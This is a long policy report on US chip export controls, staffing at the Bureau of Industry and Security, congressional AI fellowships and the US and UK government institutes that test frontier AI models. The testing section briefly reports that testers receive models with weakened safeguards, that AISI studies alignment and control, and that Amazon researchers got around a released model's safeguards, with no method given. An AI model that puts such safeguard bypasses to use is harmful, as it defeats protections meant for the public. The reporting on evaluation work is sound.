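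The data test was reasonable because training a large model means dividing the work among many chips that constantly exchange results, so slower connections should hurt training while leaving most other uses alone. But the H800's slower connections did not hurt training enough to stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-transfer test and added a limit on "performance density", a chip's processing score relative to its size. Officials told Export Compliance Daily that the new limit would catch the A800 and H800. According to one of The Wire China's sources, the Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and the other three departments refused. Buchanan has since said that he would have used the 2023 measure in 2022. That would have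 avoided a year in which Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones.

Officials made a similar mistake with chipmaking tools. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS at the time, said at an event held by the think tank CNAS (2022) that the restrictions covered tools for making logic chips at 14 nanometres and below. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.) In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China by SMIC. SMIC had used older machines to print each pattern in several simpler steps, as TSMC had done before. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this as part of a wider pattern in which officials underestimated how well China could work around technical limits.

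Thea Kendler, who ran the licensing side of BIS under Biden, defended her staff by saying that the information "changed over the time" and the rules had to change with it. Her defense is reasonable, but it means that drafting an export control never really ends, so BIS needs to keep people who can do it.

### A small regulator

BIS is tiny compared with the industry it regulates. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from it, which senators said was 10.5% of its budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. That implies an annual budget of about $190 million, while Nvidia was worth several trillion dollars.

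In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez said there were about 175 federal enforcement officers. Two export enforcement officers were in mainland China and one was in Hong Kong. He thought this was too few to stop a chip made outside the United States, sold legally to a third country and then smuggled into China. But he also thought smugglers were unlikely to deliver enough chips to make up for the controls.

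By September 2025, BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who work on export policy and licence applications, through job cuts and resignations. Tens of thousands of applications were waiting, and The Wire China reported that decisions had become very slow. Companies cannot ship while they wait for a licence, so the staff losses held up sales that officials might have approved as well as ones they would have refused, rather than simply weakening the controls. The losses also delayed work on a long-term strategy for AI chips.

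More enforcement agents would presumably have caught some chip smuggling, but no one has a good estimate of how much. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he conceded to a Senate committee that smuggling had probably occurred, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that penalties were rising, but that BIS was doing less to train companies to follow the rules.

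### What later officials changed

In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited chip exports to much of the world. Countries with an American agreement, and companies that passed a security check, could still buy large numbers of chips. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass", and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, campaigned against it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. Estevez disputes this. He told The Wire China that the administration had only said it would not enforce the rule, which was still in the regulations.

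The administration also began to allow chip sales to China. It first restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the 2023 thresholds did not cover, but in August 2025 it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which Estevez calls "multiples better than the line that we had drawn".

By then, many of the jobs held by the people who produced the 2022 rule no longer existed. The administration had closed the technology directorate at the National Security Council and a State Department office that helped coordinate chip policy. One former official compared the situation to trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists.

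Chinese companies had been legally renting banned chips in overseas data centres, which Estevez considered a bigger risk than smuggling. The US tightened its policy again with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

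The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued this rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. This complicates the choice for anyone considering a job at BIS. The agency has lost so many specialists that it badly needs new ones, and a good hire would be hard to replace. But people elsewhere made some of the most important decisions about chips in 2025 and 2026, and a BIS engineer might have had little say in them.

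Some of the work has moved to Congress. Members are considering bills on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation, and on chip-tracking rules (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress*, 2026). Another bill, the Match Act, would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. Estevez dislikes it because it would leave officials less room to negotiate with allies. A bipartisan Senate bill would give BIS technical advisory committees as part of a reform of its licensing (Bennet, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, June 2026).

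### Did these people change the outcome?

There is a fairly strong case that the group influenced the controls. Its members proposed controls, took the relevant posts and produced a rule that resembled their proposals. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who was not part of the group, told The Wire China that CSET and the national security commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. The timing also supports the case, because the rule came out about eight weeks before ChatGPT, when senior officials were busy with Ukraine and few of them thought much about AI.

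The government may have been moving toward these controls anyway. Trump's officials had already restricted Huawei and SMIC and pressed the Dutch to withhold their most advanced chipmaking machines. Estevez describes the two administrations' policies as "a continuity of action". Both parties in Congress supported the 2022 rule, and many Republicans wanted it to go further. Matheny and McGuire both worked on the commission's report, so it is only partly independent evidence of a consensus.

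The rival explanation is more convincing for chipmaking tools than for AI chips. Almost any president would probably have tightened controls on tools somewhat. But Trump's measures had mainly named particular companies, and a ban on a whole class of AI chips was a much bigger step. Doug O'Laughlin, who runs a chip consultancy, called it "one of the biggest surprises". Since it surprised a specialist, the ban was probably not inevitable in 2022, though somebody else might well have proposed it after ChatGPT. If so, the group brought the ban forward, perhaps by a year or two, and made it broader.

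It is much harder to credit any one of them than the group as a whole. If Buchanan had stayed at Georgetown, Khan or McGuire could have made the same arguments about computing power, so Buchanan's counterfactual impact may have been modest even if the group's was large. Chhabra looks harder to replace, because several former officials single out his work in getting four departments to agree. Matheny's largest contribution may have been CSET, which gathered these people before any administration wanted them. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding.

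The success may also be hard to repeat. Matheny used to ask how many other opportunities like this existed. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the team later did something similar for biology equipment, but that he knew of nothing else on the same scale.

### Whether the controls reduce long-term risk

BIS justified the 2022 rule by citing nuclear weapons, missiles, military planning and surveillance. It did not mention AI escaping human control, and Buchanan says the policy makes sense without assumptions about extremely powerful AI. People who think the rule reduced long-term risk must therefore rely on a further argument, usually that a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers and that a comfortable lead allows American companies to take more care.

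Some evidence supports the first half. Estevez says Chinese developers regard access to computing power as their biggest shortfall and have to combine larger numbers of worse chips at greater cost. But he accepts that the developers are not years behind. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, pointed out that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began.

The second half depends on what Americans do with the lead. Buchanan said that the controls give the US time, and "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". He mainly meant adopting AI for military and intelligence work, which is very different from making it safe. The controls don't require American companies to slow down, and each still competes with other American companies.

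Critics also think the controls make the rivalry worse. One observer called the 2022 rule "an act of war", and China has since restricted exports of important minerals. Estevez attributes the limits on rare earths to American tariffs. He also rejects the claim that the controls drove China to build its own chip industry, since Beijing had announced that aim in 2015. He is probably right that the aim came first, but a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, which could speed up the industry's growth.

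Mistrust may matter more than minerals for long-term risk, because some dangers from AI would be easier to manage if the United States and China cooperated. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, calls the military justification "a nice lie" and says the controls are about economic competition. If Chinese officials agree with him, they have reason to suspect that American safety proposals are also meant to hold China back.

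The controls could instead give the United States something to trade for a safety agreement. Estevez notes that arms control works by trading things that each side considers vital. So far the trades have been commercial. In May 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China, and it lifted the restrictions in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales of rare earths.

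## Fellows and staff in the US Congress

Only Congress could set chip limits that a later president could not simply relax, but few people who work there know much about AI. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, quotes Senator Ted Cruz of Texas as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with the technology. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is ...*, reported in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI.

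Some offices fill the gap with fellows, who join for a year or two while an outside organisation pays them. 80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways into policy work. Critics see them as a way for rich donors to place sympathetic people in legislators' offices. Most of that argument has been about the Horizon Fellowship.

### How the Horizon Fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Applications for its 2027 group closed on August 30, 2026. Applicants answer written questions, then complete interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Opportunity Desk, a listings site, adds that applicants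 submit a two-page CV and answers of up to 200 words, and that Horizon grades application materials blind.

The people Horizon selects keep their jobs or studies at first. From January to March they take about ten weeks of part-time remote training, in which they learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. The training ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices choose whom to accept. Most fellows start in the summer. Horizon pays them, but the host directs their work.

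Horizon offers three levels of fellowship. Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development.

| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary | Can work in Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | No, think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | Yes |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Yes |

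A recent graduate therefore cannot use the fellowship to go straight to Capitol Hill, but an engineer or lawyer with five years' experience can, even without having worked in policy.

By January 2026, Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more, its largest group so far. According to a job advert, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), group size had more than doubled since launch, and a shortage of Horizon's own staff was limiting further expansion. Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host and that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs.

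All these figures come from Horizon. The matching rate covers only people already selected from the applicants, so it does not indicate an applicant's chances. The alumni figure covers people who wanted a policy career enough to apply, and some would have found one anyway. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, interviewed several fellows, who all felt the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service. It still thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers with confidence.

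A fellow's counterfactual impact could be large because the office might otherwise have had nobody working on the subject. When an office hires an ordinary staffer, it turns down another candidate for the same salary, but a fellow costs it almost nothing. Whoever funds a fellowship therefore helps decide which subjects get extra staff.

Two older programmes work in a similar way. TechCongress, a nonprofit, places technologists with members and committees of Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run fellowships for scientists in Congress since 1973, and scientific societies fund many of the congressional fellows. The American Physical Society's congressional fellows interview on Capitol Hill and then choose an office, according to Johnson's article for the society. The AAAS programme covers every field of science and normally expects a doctorate. Horizon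 covers fewer subjects, takes historians and lawyers as well as scientists, and gets much more of its money from one source.

### What staff do all day

A staffer who works on a bill first finds out what the member wants and who will object. The staffer then sends instructions to the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan lawyers write the legal text. After that, the staffer bargains for weeks or months with other offices, agencies and lobbyists over definitions and exceptions. For a hearing, staff suggest witnesses, brief the members and draft questions for the members to ask.

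A fellow sponsored by IEEE-USA, the engineers' association, handled energy, environment and innovation policy for Senator Ben Ray Luján. The fellow compared starting the job to "being thrown into a restaurant kitchen during the dinner rush", because some bills were awaiting a vote while others had not been introduced. A summer legislative fellow, writing in Stanford University's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, noticed that offices counted the letters and calls they got from constituents, and that staff had to explain things very quickly. Deep technical knowledge is therefore not much use in these jobs unless the fellow can explain it briefly.

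Committee staff generally do more of the detailed legislative work than members' personal staff. Irwin explains that committee staff prepare briefings for the committee's members, and each member's personal staff then adapt these to the member's priorities. Personal staff also deal with constituents, the press and the member's schedule. 80,000 Hours describes a common path of starting in the personal office of a member who is active on AI, then moving to a committee after gaining experience and contacts. Relevant committees include House Energy and Commerce, which covers commercial AI and consumer protection; House Science, which oversees the federal standards agency; and the Armed Services committees, which oversee autonomous weapons.

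A personal office can still matter. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sits on none of the committees most relevant to major AI legislation, but he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act at the end of June 2026, about a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Irwin called it the only bill that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack. Moran is now hiring a fellow to work only on AI, in addition to the staffer who already covers it. But he cannot schedule a hearing on his own bill, so the fellow will have to persuade other members' staff.

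Being in the majority matters more in the House than in the Senate. A united House majority can pass a bill without the other party's votes, so minority staff have little to bargain with. Most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the majority's staff usually have to negotiate. Senators also tend to have larger personal staffs and sit on more committees, so their aides can specialise more and have more places to raise an issue. But the House has more jobs, and for many people that will matter more than these differences.

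### The GAIN AI Act and the missing author

Most stand-alone bills fail, so staff often try to attach them to a bill that Congress has to pass. The annual defence act is a common choice, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Each chamber writes its own version and negotiators from both then agree on a final text, so a provision has to survive both stages.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip controls. Senators added the bill to their version of the defence act, but the final act, which President Trump signed in December, left it out.

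Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted letters about Nvidia's relationship with China, according to the Washington Examiner's 2025 report *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill but got no reply. The fellow may have written most of it or had nothing to do with it. A senator already worried about Nvidia and China might well have introduced a similar bill without the fellow.

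Horizon's own profiles give slightly more detail about two other fellows. One worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist, spent the fellowship at the Bureau of Industry and Security and studied whether export controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology. Both got offers to stay in government. The profiles are good evidence that fellows work on important subjects, but they do not connect either fellow to a particular clause.

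This is normal for congressional work. Bills carry their sponsors' names, and staff are expected to let the member take the credit. A staffer who did excellent work on an AI bill might have nothing public to show for it, so the value of these jobs is hard to check, and both boasts and suspicions can go untested.

### The argument over who pays

The dispute began in earnest in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then leading Congress's work on AI rules with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, according to Lazzaro's (2023) account of the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage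 is being made in Washington*. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

The critics in Politico's reporting feared that these fellows would shift attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain AI companies immediately. Some also thought the proposed remedies would help the companies. The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington* recounts the AI researcher Deborah Raji's argument that only a few firms could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them further. This objection has some force because compliance costs often hurt small companies most, but it is weaker against rules that apply only to developers of the largest models.

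Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

In July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation about Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments. President Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. In his letter to Commerce, Cruz suggested that outside organisations might have supplied the missing staff, and that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from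 the inside" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

Cruz did not have much evidence for that charge. In the letter, he relied on press reports, including one that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who is Open Philanthropy's main funder, was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He also pointed out that the head of AI safety at the government's new testing institute had once worked at OpenAI. Cruz asked Commerce to list everyone on an outside assignment, what they did and the terms of their agreement. The request was sensible because agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the federal personnel office, which makes the assignments hard for outsiders to count.

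In 2025, the Washington Examiner reported that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported that two of Horizon's leaders had worked at CSET, the think tank that employed several planners of the chip controls, and that CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

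In April 2026 the newspaper published documents about Ben Buchanan, who worked on the chip controls while on an IPA assignment from Georgetown. The Washington Examiner noted that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021, around the time Buchanan and Matheny joined the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep controls on chips.

In response to the 2025 report, Horizon said that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors have a wide range of views, and that only the host directs a fellow's work. It also says that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Someone close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of export controls, and a few have published essays attacking apocalyptic claims about AI.

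Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own organisation. That is a fair explanation of the early payments, but it also confirms that the two were closely linked at the start.

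Buchanan said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The documents support Buchanan on one important point, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for his salary and benefits. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work at the White House, even though Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all of CSET's funding. His case is quite different from that of a Horizon fellow whose salary comes from donations.

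None of the published material shows a funder telling a fellow what to write, or a fellow changing a rule to benefit a funder. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Cruz's charge that AI companies were directing policy therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but his foundation's grants are not instructions from the company. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

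Stretton's objection is harder to dismiss, because a conflict of interest can exist before anyone acts on it. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, about 39% of it from Good Ventures, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The same donors support many of the nonprofits where a fellow might want to work next, so a fellow could become wary of offending those donors without being told to. Horizon could also end up with many people who worry about AI even if it doesn't screen for ideology, because such people are especially likely to apply.

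Large companies buy influence too. Lazzaro noted that five of the biggest technology firms spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But a fellow in a senator's office may be the person who decides whether a lobbyist gets a meeting. Outside-funded fellows are probably still worth having, because Congress pays for so little expertise of its own, provided that offices disclose who funds them and keep them away from matters that directly affect a funder's investments.

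Better disclosure would have to cover Congress and the agencies separately. Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner write that the IPA allows nonprofits to pay fellows in both, but Cruz's letter describes it only as a way to place people at federal agencies. The House and Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows, so a new reporting requirement under the IPA might not cover congressional fellows.

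### Jobs after the change of control

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The majority party hires most committee experts, so many Republican committee staff will lose their jobs, and Democrats will fill most of the posts that matter for AI. The Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee advertised for lawyers and other professional staff the day after the election, according to Raw Story's *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout* (2026).

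Former civil servants may have an advantage. *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that legislators and experts want people from the agencies because they know how federal programmes work in practice. For example, someone who left the Bureau of Industry and Security during the cuts could help a committee ask better questions about export licences.

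Many of the new jobs will involve investigating the Trump administration. Staff on these investigations read documents, draft letters and subpoenas, and interview witnesses. *Now hiring* (Macagnone, 2026) quotes Arya Hariharan, a former chief oversight counsel in the Senate, warning newcomers to expect scrutiny of "every footnote, every comma". Committees will probably also send demands to private companies. An AI specialist could be very useful if those companies include AI developers, but could equally spend a year on an unrelated scandal.

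Committees also have limited money. In 2025 the House spent $12.9 million on its Oversight Committee and $13.1 million on Judiciary. The new Congress must still set its committees' budgets and decide who can issue subpoenas. James Melendres, a lawyer who follows these inquiries, expects Democrats to move fast because they have less than two years to show results.

The Horizon Fellowship runs too late for this first wave of hiring. Fellows in the 2027 group will not look for hosts until April, and most will start in the summer, after committees have filled many of their permanent posts. They can still help an office that finds it needs someone to work on AI, and they may be well placed to replace the first staffers who leave.

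Almost all these jobs are partisan, so taking one makes some later posts easier to get and others harder. A Democrat who joins a committee's staff in January may gain real influence over bills but will find it hard to become a political appointee while Trump is president. A Republican committee aide faces nearly the opposite problem. People who don't want to choose a party can work in Congress's nonpartisan offices, such as Legislative Counsel or the Congressional Research Service, where they will have less say over policy but can keep their jobs when party control changes.

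On AI safety, a Republican office may be the better choice for someone who fits there, even though working for the majority usually offers more influence. Democrats will need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate and Trump's signature to make them law. Irwin reports that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to the president. Moran is one of the few who have introduced bills on the subject. A capable Republican staffer who understands AI would be hard to replace.

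## The American and British government institutes that test AI models

The American and British governments test AI models with the agreement of the companies that make them. Neither US federal law nor British law requires companies to let the government test a frontier model before release. Each country created an institute for this testing in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and both were originally called the AI Safety Institute.

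The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has about 200 staff, and the prime minister quotes its warnings to Parliament. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent director and, according to its careers page, none of its teams is hiring.

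### What the staff do

Testers get a model before the public does and set it difficult or dangerous tasks. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its cyber team measures how well a model finds flaws in software, writes code to exploit them and automates parts of an attack, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Another team measures how well models can design biological molecules. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies also hand over versions with weaker safeguards. If a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

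The results go into memos and briefings for officials. By May 2026 the American institute had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The British institute, AISI, has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026), the science department it belongs to. The two numbers are not comparable, because testers can evaluate the same model several times.

Someone who mainly worries about humans losing control of AI would probably find more relevant work in Britain. AISI studies alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it doesn't). It has also awarded more than £27 million to outside teams working on alignment. The American teams concentrate on hacking, chemistry, biology and the abilities of foreign models, and one of them measures how much AI raises productivity.

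Lawyers and policy staff make the testing possible and then try to get someone to act on the results. At CAISI, the American institute, the Partnerships team does most of this work and manages agreements with companies and universities. CAISI first had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026. The testers have no legal right to access, so they depend entirely on these agreements. Each agreement has to specify which version of a model the company will supply, how early, and who may see the results. A careless negotiator could leave the testers with access too late for their findings to affect anything.

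The Partnerships team also writes guidelines for industry and government agencies, for example on how to deploy AI agents securely. It works with the rest of NIST on voluntary standards and deals with the international bodies that set them.

British policy staff spend more of their time on ministers and foreign governments. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a director to lead its policy, national security and operations work alongside a chief research officer. The advert, *Director AISI*, asks for someone who can advise ministers clearly on what new AI developments mean for security and public policy. The director also decides what Britain wants from international cooperation on AI safety, and negotiates with developers while trying to keep the public's trust.

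### No power to stop a release

Neither institute can block a model, and unlike the European Union's AI Office, neither can fine a company. Members of the British Parliament have asked at least twice whether the government would change this. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer in the House of Lords that October, also according to Parallel Parliament.

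Regulating at the point of use means, for example, that a health regulator deals with AI in hospitals. This works less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because that danger exists before anyone puts the model to a particular use.

There is a reasonable case for leaving AISI as it is, because companies give it early access voluntarily and might share less with an institute that could punish them for what it found. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

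### The American institute since 2023

The American institute's first crisis came soon after President Trump returned to office. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February 2025. Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, targeting people on probation, which usually lasts for the first year in a federal job. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new, and thought the institute was "effectively done for".

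The institute survived. Meyer was reporting a plan, so his figures don't show how many of its staff actually left. But joining a new agency can carry a real risk of losing the job. Specialists the institute had just recruited were much less secure than someone with ten years' service elsewhere in NIST.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the American institute's name. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The standards had been voluntary, so it is unclear whether they had limited anyone. The institute nevertheless kept its main job, and Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks.

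In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director. His experience as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic made him a strong candidate, but he lost the job within days. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided against appointing him while he was still completing the paperwork. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. That explanation is plausible, because the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for not allowing unrestricted military use of its models.

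His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In June, while Fall was director, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order. The order invites companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release. Some officials complained that the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

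Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*), though Commerce had not mentioned this in its April statement to Mitchell. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

By then the White House was taking over. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press about a looser arrangement, in which the institute's officials would report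 informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which includes their account, puts the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's and roughly a twentieth of what the Bureau of Industry and Security gets to run export controls.

### How Britain hired its specialists

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had set up earlier in 2023. It also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "security" better described its focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government said AISI would no longer work on bias or disinformation. The institute has kept growing since the change and now has more than 100 technical staff.

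British civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission enforces this rule, and the law lets it make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a pilot of "class approvals".

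A class approval lets an organisation fill a small number of jobs of an agreed type without open competition. AISI had to follow set steps for each appointment, including several technical and behavioural interviews, and report regularly to the Commission. As AISI met these requirements, the Commission allowed it to make more of these appointments, and later offered the arrangement to other organisations.

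Any exception to open competition makes it easier for managers to hire people they already know. The Commission says its safeguards prevent abuse, but it is assessing its own scheme. It does publish the exceptions it approves for more senior posts, which makes them easier to check than the Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments that Senator Cruz complained about.

AISI has had trouble keeping its leaders too. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, carries enthusiastic quotes from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it lists as former chief scientist and former research director. Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security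 Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair, so AISI kept some of her knowledge.

### What the testing has changed

The best-documented American case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June 2026 the White House offices of Kratsios and Cairncross asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

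CAISI then ran more tests, and the Commerce Department approved the public launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. OpenAI complained that the delay had kept its best tools from developers and companies.

Testing therefore affected when the public got GPT-5.6, but it is much harder to say whether the tests made the model safer. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether the extra tests found a problem or led OpenAI to fix one. The White House made the decision to hold the model back. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model's abilities resembled those of Anthropic's Mythos, which had already alarmed them. CAISI's staff had informal power because more senior officials had decided to wait for their results.

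Two weeks earlier, the government had acted much more forcefully against Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use. Amazon's chief executive phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government imposed export controls on both models the next night. Anthropic then took them offline for everyone. An administration official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known the safeguards could be bypassed and released Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

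The export controls were the strongest action the United States has taken against a released model, and they began with a phone call from one of Anthropic's business partners. The government lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company's own tests showed that many less capable models could find the same software flaws. If so, Amazon's discovery had added little to the danger. A government testing institute ought to be able to check a claim like that before anyone bans a model, but Axios' account of the decision does not mention CAISI.

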